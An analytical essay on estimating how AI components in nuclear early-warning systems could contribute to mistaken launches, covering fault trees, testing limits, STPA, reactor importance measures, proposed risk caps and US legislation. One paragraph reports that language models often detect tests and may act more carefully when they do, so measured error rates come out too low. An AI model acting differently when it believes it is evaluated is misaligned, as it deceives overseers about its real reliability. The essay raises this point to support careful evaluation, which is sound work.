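The starting assumption is questionable, because few engineers would think a carefully built component is as likely to have a failure probability above one half as below it. Chu and colleagues mention an alternative, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1. After n trials without a failure, the mean is then 0.5/(n + 1), which for large n is about half the mean under the original assumption. The choice matters most when there are few trials.

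The table applies both estimates to event A in the example tree. The yearly launch rate is linear in A's probability, so using the mean of that probability gives the mean launch rate.

| Trials without failure | Mean estimate of A | 95% limit on A | Launches a year at the mean | Launches a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.26 | 0.0010 | 0.0028 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.030 | 0.00031 | 0.00051 |
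| 299 | 0.0033 | 0.010 | 0.00024 | 0.00031 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.00022 | 0.00024 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.00021 | 0.00021 |

After about 1,000 trials, more testing hardly changes the total risk, because most of the remaining risk comes from exercise and faulty data. Chu and colleagues similarly concluded that fewer tests might have been enough for their system, which contributed little to the risk of core damage because another protection system backs it up.

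The number of trials a government needs therefore depends on the rest of the tree and on the decision. In the example, the human screener leads to 0.0007 mistaken launches a year, and the AI component is safer as long as A is below 0.049. Sixty trials without a failure would show this with 95 percent confidence. Some requirements are much stricter. An older report from Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, quotes a rule that a reactor's emergency shutdown must fail less than once in 100,000 demands "with a good confidence". Showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

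A component also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that accepts 1 false indication in 100 would get through 299 trials without an error only 5 percent of the time. Testers would usually see about three errors, and they would do better to run more trials and estimate p from the errors. For example, ten errors in 1,000 trials give a mean for p of 11/1,002, or 0.011.

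Event G, in which the AI creates a false track by itself, is measured as a yearly frequency, so the evidence about it depends on the length of observation rather than the number of trials. If no such track appears in T years, the 95 percent upper limit on its frequency is about 3/T a year. Showing that the frequency is below the example value of 0.1 a year would therefore take about 30 years without a false track. Replaying old recordings from similar sensors could shorten this, but running 30 copies of the component on one live feed for a year would not, because they would all receive the same data.

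### Why such trials are hard to get

The lack of data from real nuclear attacks mainly makes it hard to estimate how often an AI component would miss one. Harmless signals arrive all the time, so engineers could run a new component silently beside the existing system and count how many of these signals it accepts as real. At the example tree's rate of 100 natural false indications a year, 299 trials would take three years and 30,000 would take 300 years. NORAD held 3,294 routine display conferences in 1983. If each counted as a trial, 299 trials would take about a month at that rate, and 30,000 would take about nine years.

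These trials would not all be independent. If sunlight strikes the same kind of cloud at the same angle on ten successive days, the component produces ten nearly identical outputs, and the tester learns little more from all ten days than from the first.

Silent operation also produces data mostly from calm periods. By Barrett and colleagues' estimates, the United States and Russia are in crisis about 0.16 percent of the time, so only about 16 of 10,000 signals collected at random would come from a crisis. If the component handled all 16 correctly, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure probability in a crisis would still be 17 percent. Crises account for about half of the mean risk in Barrett and colleagues' model, so testers need to sample them separately, which in practice means simulating them. Chu and colleagues could simulate a cooling loop because engineers understand how water and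 heat behave in pipes, but nobody has comparable equations for what sensors would pick up during the unusual flights, jamming and hurried exercises of a confrontation.

An adversary can also undermine the calculation. A failure probability of 1 in 10,000 applies only if inputs arrive by chance, but someone who discovers an input that fools the component can present it deliberately and as often as they like. A state preparing a real attack might look for ways to make the software miss it, while a third party might want to provoke a launch. Barrett and colleagues likewise acknowledge that terrorists might deliberately attack during a crisis, although their model treats the timing as random.

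Evidence gathered before an update may not apply to the new version. If the component is updated once a year and the analyst restarts the count each time, the count would never exceed 100 trials in the example country, so the limit on A would never fall below 3 percent. Engineers can partly make up for the lost trials by replaying recorded signals through the new version, but the recordings are a fair test only if nobody used them to train or adjust the component.

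As of 2026, advanced language models often suspect during tests that they are being tested. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured error rate will be too low, and more trials of the same kind will only make testers more confident in the wrong number. This problem affects components built on general language models, such as those that summarize intelligence or advise leaders on how to respond. A small classifier that labels sensor tracks can't reason about its situation, although it may respond to traces that a simulator leaves in the images. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can establish how it will behave elsewhere.

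Failures are also harder to count for a language model than for a classifier. When a classifier labels a patch of sunlight as a missile, the mistake is clear within minutes. Reviewers have to judge whether a language model's summary of intelligence overstated the danger, and two reviewers may disagree.

### Standard values and expert judgment

Reactor analysts have struggled with digital systems since the early 1990s, with mixed success. *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which six organizations independently modeled the same fictional reactor protection system. Detailed and simplified models gave essentially the same results once the organizations had agreed on common assumptions.

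The results agreed partly because of those assumptions. At first, the organizations made different choices about which components could fail together, and their results varied so much that they had to settle on a shared definition. When they later assumed that the system's two halves were independent, the failure probabilities of two of the three safety signals they compared fell about a thousandfold. The organizations had also agreed to use illustrative values for the software failure probabilities. In most of the models, software dominated the results once those values reached 1 in 1,000.

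Porthin and colleagues conclude that there is still no consensus on how to estimate the probability of software failure. Data on software failures are very limited, so analysts typically use standard values or expert judgment. Porthin and colleagues recommend checking how the result changes when those values change. Like Chu and colleagues, they left needless activations out of their exercise, so the reactor field offers little experience with the kind of error that matters most for mistaken launch.

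Members of an advisory subcommittee to the NRC were skeptical of a proposal to have experts supply weights and probabilities and help convert the density of faults in a program into a failure rate, because experts may be biased and the conversion is difficult. A program with many faults may rarely fail if its normal inputs never reach them.

Barrett and colleagues had a similar concern about their estimate of nuclear terrorism, which came from Senator Richard Lugar's survey of national security experts. The survey offered a range of probabilities from 0 to 1. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this pushed the answers above what the experts believed, because people are drawn to the numbers they are shown and tend to spread their answers over the whole range.

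Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration, which means checking experts' estimates against known outcomes. Events that a well-calibrated expert rates at 10 percent should happen about 10 percent of the time. This check works for moderate probabilities, but to check estimates of 1 in 10,000, analysts would need tens of thousands of events with that rating, about as many as the trials they would need to test the component itself.

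### Proposals to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that the methods used for reactors can be applied to AI without changes. Engineers can't divide a neural network into parts and combine their separate failure rates, as they can with a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. The network's behavior may also change with each round of training, and a general-purpose AI system may fail in ways that nobody listed.

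Their alternative begins with a systematic search for hazards. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the areas of life it could affect. For each hazard, they trace a path from the system to the harm and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimates are bands, typically one order of magnitude wide. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions with each estimate, and a report card combines the results.

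A range can be enough for some decisions. If an assessor could say only that A lies between 0.001 and 0.01, the example total would lie between 0.00022 and 0.00031 mistaken launches a year, and the AI component would be safer than the human screener across that whole range. But multiplying uncertain values widens the range quickly. If A, S, H and L were each uncertain by a factor of ten, the rate of {I, A, S, H, L} would be uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

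*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to review this work and compare two other proposals. One is to build detailed scenarios and estimate the probability of each step. The other is to use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

The example tree crudely assigns a single probability to H, the officers' failure to reject an alarm. A Bayesian network could make that probability depend on whether the AI endorsed the track, whether a second sensor confirmed it and whether there is a crisis. Analysts could then update the probabilities as results arrived from tests or real incidents. But H would need eight probabilities instead of one, because three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and five conditions would require 32. Experts would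 have to supply most of them, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts.

They also list validation as an open question, along with how to combine different kinds of evidence and who should build and maintain the models. Touzet and colleagues add that a benchmark score measures what an AI model can do, which is only one input to a risk estimate, and that nobody has validated a way to convert laboratory scores into real-world risks.

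Much of this pessimism concerns general-purpose systems. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment works when analysts can specify and limit the ways something can fail, and that a language model in an open-ended environment does not meet this condition. A classifier that can answer only "missile" or "harmless" comes much closer to meeting it. An analyst can treat the classifier as a single basic event and measure its errors without understanding its inner workings, provided the test inputs are realistic. The objection still applies fully to an AI adviser that can say anything to a leader.

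Some questions can be answered without estimating a probability. Touzet and colleagues examined five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that each combines risk estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. If an AI component has no connection to the launch equipment, its failure can't launch a missile by itself, however often it fails. Engineers can establish that there is no connection by inspecting the wiring and the software interfaces.

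### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment on redundant programs with John Knight, has a more basic objection to methods that start from failures: accidents can happen while every component works as specified, because the components can interact dangerously. In the 1995 alarm, Russian radars correctly detected a rocket and officers passed the warning up as their procedures required, so better reliability figures for the radars would not have revealed the danger.

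Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands each controller can give and what information it receives. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for why a controller might act dangerously, such as an incorrect model of the process's current state.

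Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025), in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, used STPA to study how control might pass between an operator and an AI system in a reactor. They found, for example, that the AI might be too late in asking the operator to take over, or that the operator might take over before understanding the situation. Possible reasons included gaps in the AI's training data, too much or too little trust in the AI, and a display that presents information badly. They cite a 2010 incident at the Arkansas Nuclear One plant, when operators did not finish switching a control rod from automatic to manual control and the reactor's power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds.

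The next table lists the STPA questions about one action in the example country: the AI component shows a track to the officers.

| Unsafe form of the action | Example | Place in the example tree |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld when needed | A real attack does not appear on the display | None, because it belongs to a tree for missed attacks |
| Given when dangerous | Sunlight appears as a missile | A |
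| Given too early | A track appears before the second-sensor check has finished | None |
| Continued too long | A track stays on the display after the radars have found nothing | None |

The example tree leaves out the last two rows, which are possible contributors to a mistaken launch. Both can occur without anything breaking down, since the designers may have designed the software to show tracks immediately, and the second-sensor check may be taking as long as it should.

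Defenders of fault trees can reply that a tree can include such events, just as it can include the drawbridge that opens at the wrong moment. But someone has to think of the events first, and STPA is better at prompting people to do so. STPA's results will still omit any controller or source of information that the analysts left out of their diagram.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identifies hazards but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Engineers don't need that estimate if the warning display can wait for a second sensor to confirm a track without any drawback. They should then make it wait, however rare the problem is. But waiting uses up decision time, and a government that has to weigh the delay against the danger needs to know how often officers would otherwise act on an unconfirmed track.

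For that, analysts can move the hazards that STPA finds into a fault tree. Suppose 1 in 100 false tracks from the AI component appears on the display before the check has finished, and officers treat it as confirmed. The component outputs 1.1 false tracks a year, so this path would add 1.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00011 mistaken launches a year, raising the example total by 35 percent. The 1 in 100 is another invented value. A real one would have to come from display logs or exercises with officers, and those records are easier to collect than records of nuclear crises.

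Mascherona and colleagues recommend the same order of work. Analysts look for causes with STPA, and engineers apply established good practice and add safety margins for what the analysis may have missed. They estimate probabilities last, and only if someone has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an Idaho National Laboratory method that also starts with a qualitative hazard analysis. The method identifies ways in which digital systems could fail together, estimates the probability of those failures and calculates their effect on the whole plant, so that engineers can compare designs by risk and cost.

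## Risk limits and safety reviews that could use the measures

American reactor operators use Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) and risk achievement worth (RAW) to decide which parts of a plant have to meet the strictest rules. Saltini and Pan want governments to apply methods from reactor regulation to nuclear command, starting with a numerical limit on the risk of an unintended launch.

### How operators sort reactor components

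The NRC subjects much of a reactor's equipment to "special treatment" requirements, which are meant to give greater assurance that the equipment will work under the conditions it was designed for (Federal Register, 2004). It applies them by fixed categories, such as "safety-related", rather than by estimates of risk. To reduce unnecessary burden, the NRC moved to lift these requirements from components of low safety significance. It sorts components into four classes by whether they are safety-related and whether they are significant for risk.

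The Nuclear Energy Institute, or NEI, the industry's trade association, wrote the guideline for sorting them. A component becomes a candidate for the "safety-significant" group if it exceeds any one of three cut-offs:

| Measure | Cut-off | Value that counts |
|---|---|---|
| FV | 0.005 | The sum over all the component's failures, including shared ones |
| RAW | 2 | The highest value among the component's own failures |
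| RAW of common-cause failures | 20 | The highest value among the failures it shares with others |

The cut-off for common-cause failures is higher because they disable two or more backups at once, which raises the risk more than losing one. NEI illustrates the rules with a valve that can fail to open, fail to remain closed or be closed for maintenance. Its own failures have a RAW of at most 1.7, below the cut-off. But its FV values add up to 0.011, and an event in which it and two similar valves all fail to open has a RAW of 54. All three valves are therefore candidates.

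A component below all three cut-offs still has to pass further checks. Analysts recalculate its importance with the probabilities of human error set to the high and low ends of their ranges, then do the same for common-cause failure. They also recalculate it assuming that no equipment is out for maintenance. A panel then reviews the result and considers whether the plant would keep enough layers of protection.

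Every event in the example tree would exceed the cut-offs that apply to it. Even G, in which the AI component creates a false track, has an FV of 0.03, six times the cut-off. NEI took its cut-offs from earlier reactor applications, whose models contain far more events, so the cut-offs would be of little use for ranking the few barriers in a small launch tree.

Using both measures guards against some mistakes. If the AI component accepted only 1 false indication in 10,000, event A's FV would be 0.0047, just under the cut-off, but its RAW would be 48. A barrier that fails at least half the time cannot exceed the RAW cut-off of 2, because RAW cannot be greater than 1 divided by the failure probability. If officers missed half of all false alarms, that failure would exceed only the FV cut-off.

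### The weakness of relative cut-offs

NEI's guideline warns of two ways importance measures can mislead. If analysts overestimate one large source of risk, such as flooding, every other component looks less important than it is, so NEI advises recalculating the measures without that source. Software also discards very rare cut sets to save time, but some of these would become frequent if a reliable component failed. RAW calculated from the shortened list may therefore be too low.

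FV and RAW can mislead even when the estimates are correct, because they compare a component with the total risk. A component can fall below the cut-offs simply because the risk from other sources is large. Suppose the example country also faced crises that caused another 0.022 mistaken launches a year without involving the AI component. The component's FV would drop from 0.35 to 0.0049 and its RAW from 33 to 1.4. An analyst would class it as a candidate for low significance, although its failures would still contribute to about one mistaken launch every 9,000 years.

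As the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted, a group of components can matter even if no single member does, so classifying components one at a time could relax the rules for the whole group. NEI's cut-off for common-cause failures addresses this problem only when the members fail for a shared reason.

Reactor regulators can accept relative cut-offs partly because they also have absolute targets. Saltini and Pan cite the NRC's 1986 benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should occur less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

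### Saltini and Pan's cap

Saltini and Pan distinguish prescriptive rules, which name the safety features a system must have, from performance-based rules, which set the required result and let engineers choose how to reach it. In an example they borrow from the NRC, a performance-based rule for skydiving requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

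Saltini and Pan argue that a requirement to keep a human in the loop, which is prescriptive, creates a false sense of security because it doesn't limit how often the human will be misled. They propose that countries adopt the general goal that AI in nuclear command should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and derive measurable limits from it. Their example is to keep the risk of an "accidental nuclear launch" below 1 in 10 million a year, though the case they work through is a mistaken launch.

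In that case, an AI system invents threat data. Other systems may correct the data automatically, or operators may check them against the original warning sensors. If both safeguards fail, the false data shape a recommendation to strike. Analysts would estimate the probability that every safeguard fails, do the same for all other initiating events and compare the total with the cap. If the total exceeds the cap, the government has to remove risky uses of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

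In the example tree, the path from invented data to a launch is the cut set {G, S, H, L}. It is the smallest of the three cut sets and occurs 0.00001 times a year, which is 100 times the cap. The next table compares the cap with the totals for several versions of the system.

| Version of the example system | Mistaken launches a year | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect AI component | 0.0002 | 2,000 |
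| The AI component in the example tree | 0.00031 | 3,100 |
| The human screener | 0.0007 | 7,000 |
| Two checks on one AI model (β = 0.1) | 0.0013 | 13,000 |
| The same two checks, with automation bias | 0.0057 | 57,000 |

In all five versions, officers examine the alarm and a leader decides whether to launch, so each would satisfy a requirement for human control. But the most dangerous version has 28 times the risk of the safest, which supports Saltini and Pan's criticism. The requirement is still useful, because an AI component that could launch on any displayed alarm would raise the original tree's rate a hundredfold.

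The table also shows a conflict between the general goal and the cap. Replacing the human screener with the AI component lowers the risk by more than half, which meets the general goal of not increasing risk, but the new system's risk is still 3,100 times the cap. A government that rejected the AI component for this reason and kept the screener would be choosing the more dangerous system. The cap therefore has to apply to the country's warning and command system whether or not it contains AI, as Saltini and Pan intend.

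### Limits for accidental detonation

The United States has set numerical risk limits for nuclear weapons before, but for accidental explosions rather than failures in command and early warning. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *acceptable nuclear risks*, a 1957 report from Sandia, a weapons laboratory, discussed what probability of an accidental nuclear explosion would be acceptable. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, set out the present limits in a letter in March 1968, two months after the B-52 crash near Thule and two years after another bomber scattered radioactive material over Palomares in Spain.

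*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) explains that the Walske criteria limit the probability of a nuclear explosion larger than four pounds of TNT. The limit is 1 in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal storage and operation, and 1 in a million per accident in an abnormal environment, such as a fire or a lightning strike.

These limits use different units from Saltini and Pan's cap, but they can be roughly converted. In a hypothetical arsenal of 3,000 warheads, each lasting 30 years and just meeting the first limit, the probability of an accidental explosion would be 3,000 × 0.000000001 / 30, or 1 in 10 million, a year, which equals the cap. The limit for accidents is looser in practice. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, and the Pentagon's list of them covers 1950 to 1980, so there was about one a year. At that rate, if the warheads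 just met the accident limit, the probability of an explosion would be 1 in a million a year, ten times the cap.

The criteria cover component malfunctions before the weapon receives its prearm signal, which in Walske's letter was the acceleration of launch. In a mistaken launch, the warheads would receive this signal and work as intended, so they could all explode without violating the criteria.

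Weapon designers also had to prove very low failure probabilities. Wolfgang writes that a probability of 1 in a million is almost impossible to verify because it would take tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts, more than the laboratories would ever build for the weapons. Designers instead place two independent safety subsystems in series, each with a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000. If verifying a failure probability of p takes 3/p trials without a failure, each subsystem needs about 3,000 trials.

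Weapon designers use physical design to make the failures as independent of the environment as they can. The signals that arm a weapon must be unlike any that occur in nature or in ordinary wiring, so a designer would avoid the 440-volt supply common in industry. Vital parts must also break down in a fire before the barriers around them do, just as the small tube in a sprinkler melts long before the steel. NORAD applied a similar idea when it stopped sending test messages in the format of an attack warning.

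Making two AI classifiers independent is much harder. If each accepted 1 false indication in 316 and their errors were unrelated, both would accept 1 in 100,000. If they shared 1 percent of their failures, both would accept four times as many.

### Why a limit on the AI component is not enough

To apply the cap to one barrier, an analyst can return to the straight line for total risk, F = ap + b. The barrier's failure probability p must satisfy

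p ≤ (cap − b) / a

For event A, a is 0.01 and b, the risk from the other cut sets, is 0.00021. Since b is 2,100 times the cap, the right-hand side is negative, so no failure probability for A is low enough to meet the cap.

The analyst could instead ignore the other cut sets and require {I, A, S, H, L} to meet the cap by itself. Then p could be at most 0.0000001 / 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and the example country would need 3,000 years to produce that many natural false indications. The total risk afterward would still be about 2,100 times the cap, mainly because of exercise data and faulty data. {E, H, L} would meet the cap only if such data reached the display no more than once in 100,000 years, and at NORAD this happened twice in seven months.

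A limit on the component also depends on the barriers around it. If the second-sensor check ran on the same AI model and β were 0.1, shared failures would tighten the limit on p from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. If officers rejected only half of the false alarms that the AI endorsed, the original limit would become 1 in 500,000. A certificate that a classifier is "safe for nuclear warning" would therefore be meaningless unless it described the system in which the classifier will work. Updating the second check or retraining the officers could invalidate the certificate even if the classifier stayed the same.

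Improving the barriers common to all three cut sets would be more effective. The example would meet the cap if H and L were each about 1 in 560 instead of 1 in 10. Lowering L alone to 1 in 31,000 would also be enough. But nobody can run trials of a leader's decision to start a nuclear war, so the country could appear to comply by assuming that its leaders are very cautious.

### Commitments and laws on human control

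Existing commitments apply mainly to the end of the fault tree. The 2024 statement by the American and Chinese leaders covers the decision to use nuclear weapons (event L). Section 1638 of the American defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear use. An AI component that put a false track on the display would not conflict with either one.

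Congress considered broader rules in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the next defense authorization act that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but would not prohibit its use for choosing nuclear targets. It would also require realistic tests of military AI against adversaries that adapt, and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Pentagon office that would oversee the tests faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

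Another bill, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has more detailed requirements. It treats AI that selects nuclear targets or executes a launch as a high-consequence application. Before the military could deploy such a system, a senior official would have to confirm that it had undergone realistic testing and that the department had documented its known limitations and failure modes. The system would also need operating logs and continuous monitoring. None of these requirements sets a maximum failure rate. The bill mentions nuclear command, control and communications in its definition of high-consequence uses, but not in its list of categories that the department must designate. Whether it would cover a classifier of sensor tracks might therefore depend on the secretary of defense.

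Neither proposal had become law by late October. The House passed its own defense bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Legis1, a site that follows legislation, reports that a Senate vote to move toward debate on its bill failed on July 14, with 50 in favor and 46 against. On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to add safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

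In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted by Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was referring to the analysis of large streams of data. Commitments about the launch decision do not cover this use.

### Reviews and tests that would supply data

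The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews examine whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The organization thinks that AI may invalidate both assumptions and that governments first need to understand where and how they are using it. Such a review would help establish which events belong in a fault tree and which of them share a model, a data feed or a supplier.

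The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* comes closest to a plan for measuring failure rates. It reports that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas including early-warning sensors. It proposes that several Pentagon offices, Strategic Command and the agency that maintains American warheads write a common framework for assessing such systems, with three kinds of test. Evaluators would measure a model's errors on data like the data it will process in service, which may be highly secret. They would observe operators working with the AI while tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system to see how it and its operators respond.

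| Rule or proposal | Data it could produce | Use in the example tree |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments to human control | None | None |
| Senate committee's repository | Counts of failures and near misses | A, G and E |
| Gillibrand's bill | Test results, failure modes and logs | A and G |
| Federation of American Scientists' framework | AI errors, and operators' errors when using AI | A, G and H |
| Fail-safe reviews | A map of AI uses and connections | Choice of events and gates, shared failures |

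The operator tests are especially valuable because a repository would accumulate evidence about officers very slowly. In the example country, the AI component passes on 1.1 false tracks a year, so ten years of records would contain about 11. The officers would probably not face any serious false alarms in that time, since one reaches them only every 32 years, so their error rate has to come from exercises. To estimate the AI component's part in their errors, evaluators would also have to show them false tracks that the AI has endorsed, rather than a normal mixture of right and wrong advice.

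None of these proposals would provide a value for L. Without one, analysts could still compare AI designs that don't affect the leader's readiness to launch, but they could not test compliance with an absolute cap.

### Objections to a numerical cap

A government can use a risk limit internally, even though it might never release the data. Rowan writes in *A Perfect Record* that the United States already uses risk assessment to certify that its nuclear weapon systems meet numerical and other criteria. NORAD stopped publishing its alarm counts in the mid-1980s, and a realistic launch tree would show an enemy which barriers to attack. But secrecy prevents outside criticism, which mattered a great deal for reactors. Hal Lewis's committee could show that the *Reactor Safety Study* understated its uncertainties only because it could examine the study. A secret launch tree would need reviewers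 who have access to the data but do not work for the command they are reviewing.

False precision is a more serious difficulty. A record without mistaken launches would have to last 30 million years to show, by itself, that the rate is below the cap. An estimate from a fault tree depends on the tree being complete. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysts have overlooked a pathway that causes one launch every 1,000 years. This possibility alone adds an average of one launch per million years to the expected rate, which is ten times the cap. Analysts would have to be almost certain that they had missed nothing, and the history of false alarms gives little reason for that confidence.

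The uncertainty is less of an obstacle to showing that a system exceeds the cap. In the 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues, even the low end of the range, 0.0002 mistaken launches a year, is 2,000 times the cap. That estimate relies on old data and generous launch probabilities, so it doesn't prove that the United States and Russia exceed the cap today. But it suggests that governments are more likely to learn how far they exceed such a limit than to show that they meet it.

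Countries also couldn't verify one another's compliance. Saltini and Pan criticize human-control commitments for this reason, but their own cap is at least as hard to check, since an inspector would need the other side's fault tree and failure data. Diplomatic conditions are also poor, and Kimball points out that the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in 2026. The best reply is that countries have their own reasons to comply, because nobody benefits from launching by mistake, but this is less convincing for a country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike. Saltini and Pan expect that states at a disadvantage may accept more risk from AI in exchange for faster decisions.

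Finally, officials who want an AI system might adjust uncertain inputs until the total falls below a numerical limit and then present the result as proof of safety. In reactor regulation, numerical limits can loosen rules as well as tighten them. NEI's cut-offs are meant to identify components that no longer need special treatment, although a low number alone isn't enough to exempt a component. Saltini and Pan likewise want to keep several layers of protection that are unlikely to fail together, and they accept that risk assessment handles human and organizational failures poorly. A government could combine a numerical limit with a flat prohibition on AI that can launch weapons, which would apply however low the estimated risk was.

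Saltini and Pan concede that countries may be unable to quantify these risks with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would expose the weakness of relying on human control. That is a good reason to try, but in either case officials would have no test for deciding which AI components to install, and would have to rely on comparisons that need less evidence. If the other barriers in the example tree worked equally well with either screener, about sixty trials without a failure would show that the AI component is safer than the human screener, but no number of trials of the AI component could show that the country meets the cap.
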